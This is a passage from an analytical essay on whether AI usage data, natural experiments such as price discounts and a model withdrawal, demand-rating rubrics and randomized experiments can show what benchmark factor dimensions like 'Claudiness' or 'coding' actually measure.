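OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes the best-documented case, a 50% discount on two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, from July 27 to August 14, 2026. The flagship, Sol, stayed at full price. Daily tokens rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna from before the discount, but only 1.11-fold for Sol. Dividing by Sol's growth gives increases of about 5-fold for Terra and 12-fold for Luna.

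Sol launched on July 9, the same day as Terra and Luna, but its usage stayed nearly flat until August 17, when it got its own 50% discount and usage jumped immediately. This makes it less likely that Terra and Luna's usage grew just because people were gradually adopting new models.

The size of the effect is harder to estimate because OpenAI also cut its list prices on July 30, by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. Luna's price per million input tokens fell from $1.00 to $0.50 with the discount, then to $0.10 with the list-price cut, and rose to $0.20 when the discount ended. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI attributed the list-price cut to more efficient systems, a reason unrelated to customer demand. But Axios also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models, and responding to competition would make the cut a less clean experiment.

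Usage after the discount is even harder to interpret. About 32% of the customers who had used Terra or Luna during the discount kept using one of them in the next six days, but average daily tokens were 38% higher than during the discount. OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", or very large customers. Luna also still cost 80% less than at launch, so the original conditions hadn't returned.

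Even so, the discount is strong evidence that price and access can affect usage much more than capability does over a few weeks. The figures below are shares of all OpenRouter tokens, calculated from OpenRouter's reported totals.

| | Before the discount | During the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Terra and Luna | 0.7% | 7.8% |
| Other OpenAI models | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Other developers' models | 92.9% | 87.6% |

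Terra and Luna's combined share grew elevenfold while their benchmark scores stayed the same. An analyst comparing token share with factor scores would have had very different data in mid-July than in August.

Three quarters of the gain came from other developers, as OpenRouter emphasizes, because they had nearly all the tokens to begin with. But they lost about 6% of their initial share, whereas OpenAI's other models lost more than a quarter of theirs. Customers seem to treat models from the same developer as closer substitutes. This could be because the models have similar abilities or because the customers already use OpenAI, which is the developer-control dilemma again. Some of OpenAI's older models were probably also losing customers to the GPT-5.6 series before the discount.

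### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Its other models stayed available. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by July 1.

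Usage of Fable 5 fell to zero during the withdrawal, but its row in the score matrix did not change. A table of total tokens for June would include at most 12 days of its normal usage and would make one of the strongest models on the market look unpopular.

The order is attractive as a natural experiment because it came suddenly and Anthropic didn't choose the date. But it was related to capability. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the government relied partly on its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, which it is unlikely to have used against a weak model. Comparing the withdrawn models with the rest would therefore be misleading. Comparing the same customers before and after June 12 would be safer, because no model's abilities changed that day.

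The most useful evidence would be where those customers went. Customers who wanted the skills at the Claude end of the second dimension should have moved to models near that end, whoever made them, while customers loyal to Anthropic should have moved to its other models, including ones with quite different factor scores. As with the discount, the analyst should compare each model's gain with its earlier share, since widely used models would gain the most tokens even if customers switched at random. OpenRouter could trace these moves because it can follow individual accounts over time.

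The published evidence is much more limited. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that the cheap open-weight model MiniMax M3 was the third most popular among Kilo's users on OpenRouter after the withdrawal, but it doesn't give the model's earlier rank. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a news article from August 2026, reports that the limits on Fable largely caused a slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth in June, and that growth then recovered. Revenue doesn't show which models customers used instead.

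The models' return is less informative than their withdrawal, because several things changed around the same time:

- **Access came back in stages.** Mythos 5 had returned a week before the controls ended, but only for some "trusted" US organizations, according to Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).
- **A strong rival appeared.** OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, as Willison (2026) records, and launched the series more widely on July 9.
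- **Anthropic changed its plans.** It had intended to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions, but from July 20 it included the model in its Max and Team Premium plans for up to half of a customer's usage limit. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thinks competition from Sol forced this decision.

If Willison is right, access to Fable 5 in late July depended partly on how capable a rival was. An analyst who treated the change in access as unrelated to capability would then reintroduce the bias that the natural experiment was supposed to remove.

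### What natural experiments leave unnamed

Price changes are common enough that an analyst could combine many of them. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) counted 732 changes among 421 paid models in 90 days. About four in ten returned a model to an earlier price, which helps because usage should then return to its earlier level. But 97% of the changes were to open-weight models, and only 6% of closed models changed price. The method would therefore work worst for Claudiness, since Claude models are closed. It is also harder to be sure that customers of an open-weight model got the same model throughout, because hosts may compress or modify the version they run.

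If an analyst solved these problems and removed the effects of price and access, the adjusted usage shares might still rise with the second dimension. Customers would then probably want something that the high-scoring models have. But the adjusted shares would fit the labels "coding", "computer use" and "Claudiness" equally well, because changing the label doesn't change the factor scores.

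## How the evaluated models shape their own usage data

AI models affect the usage data, so usage would not be a fully independent check on benchmark scores even if every model had the same price and access. Models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job, language models sort the usage logs into categories, and software agents choose which models to call.

Personnel psychologists have long faced a similar problem when checking hiring tests against supervisors' ratings. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a critical reasoning test and then rates that employee's decision-making. The score could affect the rating as much as the employee's real ability does. This is called criterion contamination, and here it makes the test look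 more valid than it is. Personal feelings can also contaminate a rating. *Potential sources of criterion bias in supervisor ratings used for test validation* (Lefkowitz and Battista, 1995) found that supervisors' liking for their subordinates had a very large association with the ratings, independent of ability.

A model's usage should rise when it does its customers' work better, just as a supervisor's rating should rise when an employee does better work. But usage data is contaminated when usage rises because customers have seen the benchmark scores, or because the model has a habit unrelated to the ability named in the dimension's label.

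### Users learn which tasks to bring

Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. New users send it 100 of each and succeed with 120 of the 200, or 60%. A few months later, they have learned what it can do, so they send 180 easy tasks and 20 hard ones and succeed with 168, or 84%. An analyst who used the success rate as a criterion would see a large improvement, even though the model hadn't changed.

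In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. Comparing users within the same narrow task reduced the gap to about 3 points, and also accounting for the model, the country and the kind of use raised it to about 4. So choosing easier or more suitable tasks probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it. The rest could come from better prompting or from survivorship, since people who got poor results may have left before six months.

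Users also match models to tasks. Among paying users of Claude.ai, Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, handled 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Its share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 in the hourly wage of the job a task belongs to, and by 2.8 points for the same increase among developers using Anthropic's API. We would expect this if users knew where the extra ability was worth paying for.

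But the product may matter more than the task. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus served 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and only 10% of conversations in its chat and office-work products. An analyst who compared Opus's share of coding with its share of everything else would partly be measuring the difference between these products.

People's habits also change when a model gains a new ability. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), messages about images and other media reached 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image model in April. The share had been growing all year, so the release can't explain all of the increase.

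OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many distinct tasks. The task count includes every task a user has ever tried, so it can't fall. The rise in messages is better evidence that people find more uses with experience, but the models improved over the same months, which could also explain it. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives both explanations for an earlier rise in usage.

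### The same work can take more tokens

SIOP's guide also lists "scale unit bias", which occurs when the units of a criterion are unequal. Tokens have this problem because, as OpenRouter warns, models differ in how much they write and in how they divide text into tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues include a model's internal reasoning in its completion tokens, so when a model reasons at length before a short answer, all of that reasoning counts toward its usage.

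Suppose two models each handle 100 identical requests, one using 2,000 tokens per request and the other 8,000. Customers have used them equally, but the second model accounts for 80% of the tokens. Models that reason at length also tend to do well on reasoning benchmarks. A dimension labeled "reasoning" could therefore correlate with token share even if customers divided their requests evenly.

Agents can make this worse, because an agent typically sends the history of its work back to the model at every step. If each step adds $v$ tokens and the job takes $n$ steps, the total is

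$$v(1+2+\dots+n) = \frac{v\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If each step adds 500 tokens to the context and the model processes the whole context every time, a 20-step job uses 105,000 tokens and a 40-step job uses 410,000. A less able model that needed 40 steps instead of 20 would look almost four times as popular when usage is measured in tokens.

Customers who pay by the token may respond by giving a wordy model less work. Suppose the number of jobs they give it falls with the cost per job. If $p$ is the price per token, $T$ the tokens per job and $\lambda$ the price coefficient, then

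$$\text{total tokens} \propto T \times (pT)^{-\lambda} = p^{-\lambda}\,T^{1-\lambda}$$

Doubling the tokens per job would raise total tokens by 24% under Zhang and colleagues' main estimate of $\lambda$ (0.69), but cut them by 45% under their alternative value (1.87). Wordiness could bias token share in either direction, depending on $\lambda$, which nobody has estimated well. Subscribers usually pay a fixed fee, so they have less reason to avoid a wordy model.

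Counting requests removes the effect of length, but Claude Code splits a coding job into many smaller calls, which Anthropic's index labels as separate tasks. Counting requests and counting tokens can give very different results. In one week of late October 2026, OpenAI had 18.5% of the requests on OpenRouter and Tencent had 1.8%, yet Tencent's Hy4 preview and OpenAI's most-used model, GPT-6 Luna, each processed about 9 trillion tokens. Requests to Hy4 preview were probably much longer, but these totals don't show whether customers sent more text or the model wrote more.

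Token counts also depend on the mix of work. In Anthropic's June data on work conversations, a conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. When usage is measured in tokens, the app therefore counts at least fifteen times as much as the explanation. Counting finished jobs would be fairer, but someone would have to decide what each job was and whether the model finished it.

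### Language models sort the usage logs

Companies mostly use language models to make those decisions. Microsoft's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* describes automatic labeling of hundreds of millions of Bing Chat conversations a week. OpenAI used GPT-5 to classify the messages in the large 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, according to coauthor David Deming's newsletter, forklightning. In the guide to its public usage data, OpenAI tells researchers to treat such labels as inferred categories.

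Claude has even more influence on the measure of success that Anthropic (2026) introduced in the January edition of the index, because it judges whether its own conversations succeeded. An outside check is most needed when Claude can't recognize a certain kind of bug, since it may write code with that bug and then wrongly rate the conversation a success.

According to a Harvard news report (2025), the ChatGPT researchers compared their labels with human ones, and tests on a public set of conversations showed that the sorting was accurate. A critique of the study, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that the comparison used only 149 conversations. That is about six for each of the 24 detailed topics in OpenAI's classifier.

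The human annotators also disagreed with each other. Their kappa for a conversation's topic was 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement on 20% of conversations, they agreed on about 57%. For the quality of the interaction, kappa was only 0.13. The classifier may well match people about as often as they match each other, but that is not a high standard for a criterion.

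Random classification errors make different kinds of use look more alike than they are. Suppose a model has 60% of all programming requests and 20% of all translation requests, and the two uses are equally large. If the classifier mislabels a random fifth of programming requests as translation and a random fifth of translation requests as programming, the model's measured shares are 52% and 28%, and the gap falls from 40 points to 24. A dimension specific to coding would then seem to predict translation as well, and the analyst might wrongly reject the label "coding".

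Errors that depend on the model are more serious. The June edition of Anthropic's index labels each conversation by its main output, such as a document or an app. If one model responds to a request for budgeting help with written advice and another builds a spreadsheet tool, the same request ends up in two categories, and the label partly describes how the model tends to respond.

Category definitions can also mislead. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, "translation" covers everything Google's text classifier files under language resources. A dictionary question may count as translation, while a request to translate a contract may count as legal work. With a better definition, translation customers might appear more or less loyal to old models.

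Comparisons over time are hard for the same reason. Harvard reported that information seeking rose from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages between July 2024 and July 2025. In *ChatGPT Data*, Southern (2026) reports a share of about one in five in the October 2026 data and notes a smaller increase than in earlier data. People may have moved some of their searches elsewhere, or the classification may have changed.

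An analyst could test how much the classifier matters by relabeling the same sample with another developer's model and checking whether the correlations change. This would be especially useful when a language model has also proposed the factor names, as in Maimon and colleagues' study. The factor names and usage categories might then match only because similar models use similar words for similar texts.

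### Agents choose on their users' behalf

A growing share of the demand for AI comes from software. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Someone who reads only a fraction of the output can easily miss that an agent picked the wrong model for a subtask.

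Some of this software, such as the *HyDRA* routing system, chooses models by benchmark score. This is the closest parallel to the supervisor who has seen the test score. Traffic through such a router would correlate with the benchmarks even if they measured nothing useful.

Other agents choose for themselves. The best evidence on their tastes comes from hotels. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 language models 3,600 booking tasks built from 179 real hotels in New York. Each task offered two or three hotels with details such as price, review score and chain, and each model saw every task in two orders. For pairs of hotels, the analysis uses a logit model:

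$$\Pr(A) = \sigma\big(c + f(p_A) - f(p_B) + (x_A - x_B)^{T}\gamma\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $c$ is the effect of being in the first position, $f$ is the effect of price $p$, and $\gamma$ contains the weights on the other details $x$.

Five models chose whichever hotel came first in 88% to 100% of cases. Most of the five were small, but some even smaller models did consider the hotels' details. Among the other 23, more capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not determine what they chose. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked hotels at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Models in the same family also differed. GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for an extra point in the review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the family, would pay $500.

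If agents choose AI models in the same way, usage shares depend on which agents make the choice. A company that replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 Nano as its purchasing agent could shift its spending from cheap models to highly rated ones, even though none of those models had changed. If a platform listed its models alphabetically, some agents would favor those near the top.

Hotel choices are only a stand-in for choices between AI models. An agent may have learned a lot about AI models from its training data, and it might favor models from its own developer. Kireyev found that models from the same developer were no more alike in their hotel-chain preferences than models from different developers, but that doesn't show whether an agent would favor its own developer's models.

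Ideally, an analyst would separate requests where a person picked the model from requests where software did. Aubakirova and colleagues describe request records that include the model, the token counts and whether the request used tools, but they don't mention a field showing whether a person or software picked the model.

### The slower loop through training

Usage can also change the abilities that benchmarks measure. Developers see what customers use their models for and have good reason to make the next version better at those tasks. Aubakirova and colleagues credit frequent releases with letting Qwen and DeepSeek models adapt quickly to new kinds of work.

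Suppose two models start with a skill of 0, and each unit of usage adds 0.1. One is the default in a popular app, so it gets 10 units of usage while the other gets 5. Their skills become 1.0 and 0.5. Across many such pairs, an analyst would find a strong correlation between skill and usage, even though skill caused none of the usage.

The benchmark is accurate in this example, because the difference in skill is real by the time anyone measures it. But it would be a mistake to conclude that customers chose the first model for its skill.

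The loop can also exaggerate a real preference. Let $s_t$ be the gap in skill between the two developers' models in generation $t$. Suppose that half of any gap disappears by the next generation as rivals catch up, that being the default is still worth 5 units of usage, and that each unit of skill attracts 2 more. Then

$$s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + 0.1\,(5 + 2s_t) = 0.7\,s_t + 0.5$$

The skill gap starts at zero, grows to 0.5, then 0.85, and eventually settles at about 1.67. The usage gap is then about 8.33 units. An analyst who divided the usage gap by the skill gap would conclude that each unit of skill attracts 5 units of usage, when it attracts 2.

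The same process could help create a second dimension. Anthropic reports that tasks from computer and mathematical jobs made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that coding help had fallen to 4.6% of ChatGPT requests. The companies define their categories differently, so the real difference may be smaller. But if each developer trains for the customers it already has, their models will come to differ in the same ways their customers do. "Claudiness" might then partly reflect who Anthropic's customers were a few years ago, and its correlation with programming usage would be expected.

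A model version's weights are fixed at release, so its usage can't have affected its own benchmark scores. Usage of the previous version may have affected them, and the new version often inherits that version's customers and its place as the default model. An analyst could test whether usage influences later capabilities by checking whether a version's usage in one kind of work predicts how much its successor improves at that work. A general improvement would be weaker evidence, since revenue from a popular model can fund any kind of training.

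**Performative prediction.** Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. Let $\theta$ be the settings of a predictive model, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of the data that appear once people act on its predictions, and $\ell$ a measure of its error. The settings $\theta^*$ are *performatively stable* if

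$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta^*)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

A model's settings are stable if refitting the model to the data it helped to produce returns the same settings. Repeated refitting provably reaches such settings if the error function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the predictions.

A stable relationship between a score and usage doesn't show that the score's label is right. Suppose an analyst publishes a "coding" score that has nothing to do with coding, and buyers trust it enough that each unit of the score raises standardized programming usage by 0.5. The analyst can regress usage on the score every month, get 0.5 each time, and predict usage well, even though the label is false. If programmers move to the high-scoring models and developers then improve those models at programming, the label could gradually become true.

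### When adaptation is informative

One could object that usage is worth studying because people adapt to the models. They try a model on many tasks and keep using it for the ones where it succeeds, so their habits contain information that no benchmark has. A programmer who has used three models for a year may know more about their relative strengths than anyone could learn from a score matrix.

This is often right, but the analyst has to compare usage with how much of each kind of work people have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions but only an estimated 27.6% of their time. Its share of sessions was about 1.2 times its share of their work, which suggests that Claude is relatively useful for it. The 33.7% alone would mostly reflect how much data researchers have to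 analyze. The scientists in Anthropic's study also ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analyzing data, so heavy use doesn't show that a task matters most.

The comparison must also include several models. One developer's data can show that its customers prefer using Claude for analysis to using it for other things, but a rival might be better at both. Adaptation is most informative when customers have tried the alternatives on their own tasks, can switch easily, and haven't simply followed a published ranking.

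Above all, users must be able to tell whether the model succeeded. This can be hard when they use AI for work they were never trained in, as many people now do. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) found that 43.5% of occupation-specific messages from US users concerned tasks from another occupation. ChatGPT itself assigned the messages to work activities, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*. A marketer who fixes a website with ChatGPT can see whether the page loads, but a shop owner who asks it to review a contract may not discover a missed clause for years, and will probably keep using it for contracts in the meantime.

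## Experiments and task annotation as other sources of meaning

Researchers can also investigate what a dimension means without usage records, which depend on what customers bought. They can rate benchmark questions for the abilities each one requires, change what models are trained on, or assign models to workers at random.

### Rating the questions first

A factor analyst starts with scores and then has to guess what the dimensions mean. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) defined the dimensions first in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one thing that can make a question hard. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Every rubric has levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above,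 with three example questions per level.

In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be rated level 4 for modeling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the result is called ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

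To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they compare its success rate at each level of demand, leaving out questions that demand more on any other scale. Then they fit an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}}$$

where $d$ is the demand level, $a$ is the steepness and $\theta$ is the ability, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. It answers 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

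This method also removes the freedom to rotate the dimensions, because the ratings serve as the loadings and the researchers fix them before looking at any model's answers.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor uses a question's 18 ratings, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, to estimate whether the model will get the question right. In an essay promoting the method, the ADeLe Team reports the predictors' accuracy on the measure that Hardy and colleagues used, where 0.5 is chance. The average across the 15 models is 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and drops only to 0.80 for questions from tasks that the predictors had never seen. On new tasks and benchmarks, predictors that used the ratings also beat those that used the text of the questions.

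The predictor's accuracy is better evidence for the ratings as a set than for the name of any one scale, because the predictor uses all the ratings together. A linear predictor would do equally well with any 18 independent mixtures of the 18 scales. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of abilities is not that important as long as researchers then build predictive models. If several lists of abilities predict about equally well, predictive accuracy can't show which list has the right names.

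### ADeLe's case against unnamed factors

The ADeLe Team objects to factor analysis because its results depend on which models are in the sample. If nearly all models have an ability, or nearly all lack it, that ability creates little difference in their scores and no factor for it will appear. This matters less in psychology because human populations change slowly, but a new generation of AI models can change the factors within months. As an example, the team cites the three factors found by Burnell and colleagues and the one factor found by Ilić.

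This is a good objection to treating factors as a complete list of abilities. The team also objects that it is inconsistent to say models have only one to three abilities when their performance is so uneven across tasks. This objection is weaker, because a factor analysis counts the ways in which models differ from each other. If every model wrote good essays and misread clocks, each one would be uneven, but a factor analysis would correctly find no difference between them.

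ADeLe also gives a reason to distrust labels taken from benchmark names. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those their questions demanded, and found no overlap for nine of them. The standard was strict, since a benchmark counted as measuring an ability only if it had enough questions at every level of that ability. Still, an analyst who names a factor after the "reasoning" benchmarks that load on it could easily be wrong.

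ADeLe's main weakness is that its names come from the people who wrote the rubrics and the model that applied them. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people, so the rubrics are clear enough to apply consistently. But people and GPT-4o could agree that a question needs logical reasoning while another model answers it from memory. Rating how unusual each question is helps, but only if the rater can tell what a model is likely to have seen.

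GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models evaluated, and it was the most predictable on both familiar and new tasks. The lead is small (0.88 against 0.87 for the next model on familiar tasks), so it could be chance. It could also mean that the ratings partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular. Repeating the ratings with another developer's model would help distinguish these explanations.

Scores on some of the scales depend on different properties of a model, which is evidence that the scales are distinct. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length did better on logical and quantitative reasoning. Other scales are harder to separate. Ratings for learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with ratings on two other scales, so few questions in the set could be used to distinguish those abilities. The first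 version also covers only text, which makes it a poor source of names for Burnham's second component, where several of the main benchmarks involve operating a computer.

### Giving every model the same practice

Another way to find out what a dimension means is to change something about the models and see whether the dimension changes. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies an obvious thing to change, which is how much developers prepare their models for the kinds of tasks evaluators will use. Developers often know what those kinds of tasks will be and prepare their models for them. This distorts comparisons between models that were prepared to different degrees, though it isn't cheating, since the models needn't see the test questions.

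A short formula shows how uneven preparation could create a second dimension. Suppose model $i$'s score on benchmark $b$ is

$$x_{ib} = \mu_b + \ell_b t_i + m_b p_{ib}$$

where $\mu_b$ is the benchmark's baseline, $t_i$ is the model's general ability, $p_{ib}$ is how much it has practised that kind of task, and $\ell_b$ and $m_b$ measure how much each one matters. If some developers give their models a lot of practice at coding, scores on all the coding benchmarks rise together and a coding dimension appears. If every model then gets enough practice to reach the same level $p_b$, the last term is the same for all of them. It becomes part of the benchmark's baseline, and the coding dimension disappears.

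Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They trained 1,464 copies, one for each pairing of model and benchmark, on the benchmark's training questions and tested each copy on separate questions from the same benchmark. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well two benchmarks agreed. Tau is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. With the training, the average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there were no ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of model pairs, up from 76%.

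The score matrix also became simpler. The table shows the share of variance that each of the first two principal components explains, with figures from the 2026 conference version.

| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 models, as released | 70% | 13% |
| All 61 models, after equal training | 86% | 7% |
| 26 Qwen models, as released | 74% | 9% |
| 26 Qwen models, after equal training | 93% | 2% |

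The researchers describe the matrix after training as "essentially rank one". In a matrix of exactly rank one, a single dimension accounts for every difference between models. The description fits the Qwen models well but is a bit strong for the full set, where the second component kept about half its share.

The researchers also measured how well each model, without the extra training, predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For models without instruction tuning, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after the extra training (tau = 0.78). The remaining dimension therefore reflects something that was already in those models, not just a similarity created by the extra training. It also rises with the amount of computing power used to train them.

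Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite this study when they relate their second dimension to task preparation. The study makes that explanation plausible but doesn't test their dimension. Its models have at most 14 billion parameters, and its benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice tests of language, common sense and school subjects, while the "domain lean" depends on long documents, coding, web search and competition math. Nobody has given the leading commercial models equal training in those tasks and then recomputed the dimension.

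The choice of benchmarks may also have favored the result. The researchers dropped six benchmarks because of problems during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Uneven practice is a poor explanation for score differences on a benchmark where practice makes little difference. Training on a benchmark also teaches a model the answer format, so some of the second dimension may have reflected familiarity with the format rather than experience with the subject.

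Even if the second dimension reflects only preparation, customers may still want what it measures. Someone who buys a model for coding benefits from its training in coding, and most customers use the model as the developer released it. The dimension could therefore disappear once models receive equal training and still predict programming usage. Together, these results would suggest that it measures a skill that developers chose to train and customers wanted.

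Equal training is hard to extend to commercial models because some developers don't let outsiders train them, and many newer benchmarks have no training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need a set of training questions. It trains each model on a single example and then uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions. This brought the rankings on two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, closer together. The method still only works on models that researchers can train.

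A more direct way to test a label would be to train models in one skill only. If a dimension is correctly labeled "coding", extra practice at coding should raise a model's factor score on it without changing its score on a "translation" dimension. The model's scores should also rise on coding benchmarks not used in the training. Otherwise, it may only have learned one test. This experiment comes close to the evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for, because researchers change the ability and observe the scores.

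### Adding model size to the factor model

The dimension that remains after equal training rises with computing power, so some or all of it may simply be model size. Kearns, whose combined model adds size to a factor model, examines this with statistics instead of an experiment, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning and language tests.

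In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounts for 72% of the variance that the factors explain. In the combined model, the three largest of five factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%, which is why Kearns considers the dominant factor a stand-in for size. However, the combined model both adjusts for size and spreads out scores near the floor and ceiling. A version that only spreads out the scores gives almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale probably explains why the dominant factor disappeared. The better evidence about size is that it accounts for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, which leaves about half unexplained.

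Kearns also tested whether the combined model predicts unseen tasks better. For each of the 19 tasks, the procedure was as follows:

1. Estimate every model's capabilities from the other 18 tasks.
2. Learn how those capabilities relate to the remaining task, using the lowest 80% of its scores.
3. Predict the highest 20%.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Combined model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
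| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The combined model may predict unseen tasks a little better than principal components, but the evidence is weak. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). Comparing the two methods task by task, which suits these data better, gives a p-value of about 0.18. About 70% of the difference in average error comes from one task, about the chronological order of events. The combined model did beat size alone on all 19 tasks, which is a good reason to think that the capability estimates contain more than size.

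All 19 tasks come from one collection and have similar formats, so this isn't yet a test on a different benchmark. Kearns also stresses that the analysis is observational, so it can't show that capabilities cause the scores.

### Assigning models to workers at random

Random assignment deals with a different problem, which is that people usually choose their own models. Skilled workers may choose better ones, and a discount may attract customers with easier tasks. If a researcher assigns models at random, the groups should be similar apart from the model. Natural experiments can only approximate this.

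Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a large preregistered experiment of this kind. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks, each with one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress reduced the time per task by 8%. Merali attributes 56% of the gains to more computing power and 44% to better algorithms. The gains were significantly larger for analytical tasks than for agentic work with tools.

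Time is an imperfect measure because a model that writes slowly makes people wait even when its answer is excellent. Grades don't depend on the model's speed. In an earlier experiment (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or without one. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. This suggests that general progress in AI helps with translation, even though OpenRouter's translation customers are slow to leave old models.

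Neither experiment can separate two capability dimensions as it stands. Merali relates the results to computing power and model progress, which probably follow the general dimension closely. The smaller gains in agentic work could mean that it requires a separate ability that had improved more slowly, or that people had more trouble using the tools, whichever model they had.

The lottery makes the groups of workers comparable, but the models can still differ in ways other than the dimension being studied. A model with a high factor score on the second dimension may also be faster or write more clearly. Adding participants wouldn't solve this problem, and it wouldn't increase the sample size for a question about dimensions, which is the number of models, here 13. If average results correlated at 0.5 with the second dimension, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.82.

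A better design would pair models that are equal on the general dimension and far apart on the second. The experiment would randomly assign each worker one model from the pair and one of two kinds of task. If the second dimension contrasts coding with math, one model should do better on the coding tasks and the other on the math tasks. If each model's advantage were 0.2 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 200 independent tasks in each of the four combinations of model and task type for an 80% chance of detecting the pattern. It would also need several pairs from different developers, because the models in a single pair would differ in too many other ways.

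### Combining these designs with usage data

Demand ratings could make usage data much more informative. A platform could rate a sample of customers' requests with the ADeLe rubrics, instead of only sorting them into topics such as programming and translation. Take two models with abilities of 3.5 and 2.5 in logical reasoning, and suppose that the steepness $a$ is 2. Their success rates would be:

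| Demand for logical reasoning | Stronger model | Weaker model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| Level 3 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Level 5 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

If customers choose models for their logical reasoning, the stronger model's advantage in usage should be largest around level 3, because both models can do the easy requests and neither can do the hardest ones. A famous brand or a default setting should help a model about equally at every level, so neither would explain a peak in the middle well. The peak also shouldn't appear when the analyst sorts the requests by a demand on which the two models are equal. The pattern would be weaker among customers who send all their requests to one model, so the best data would come from those who use several.

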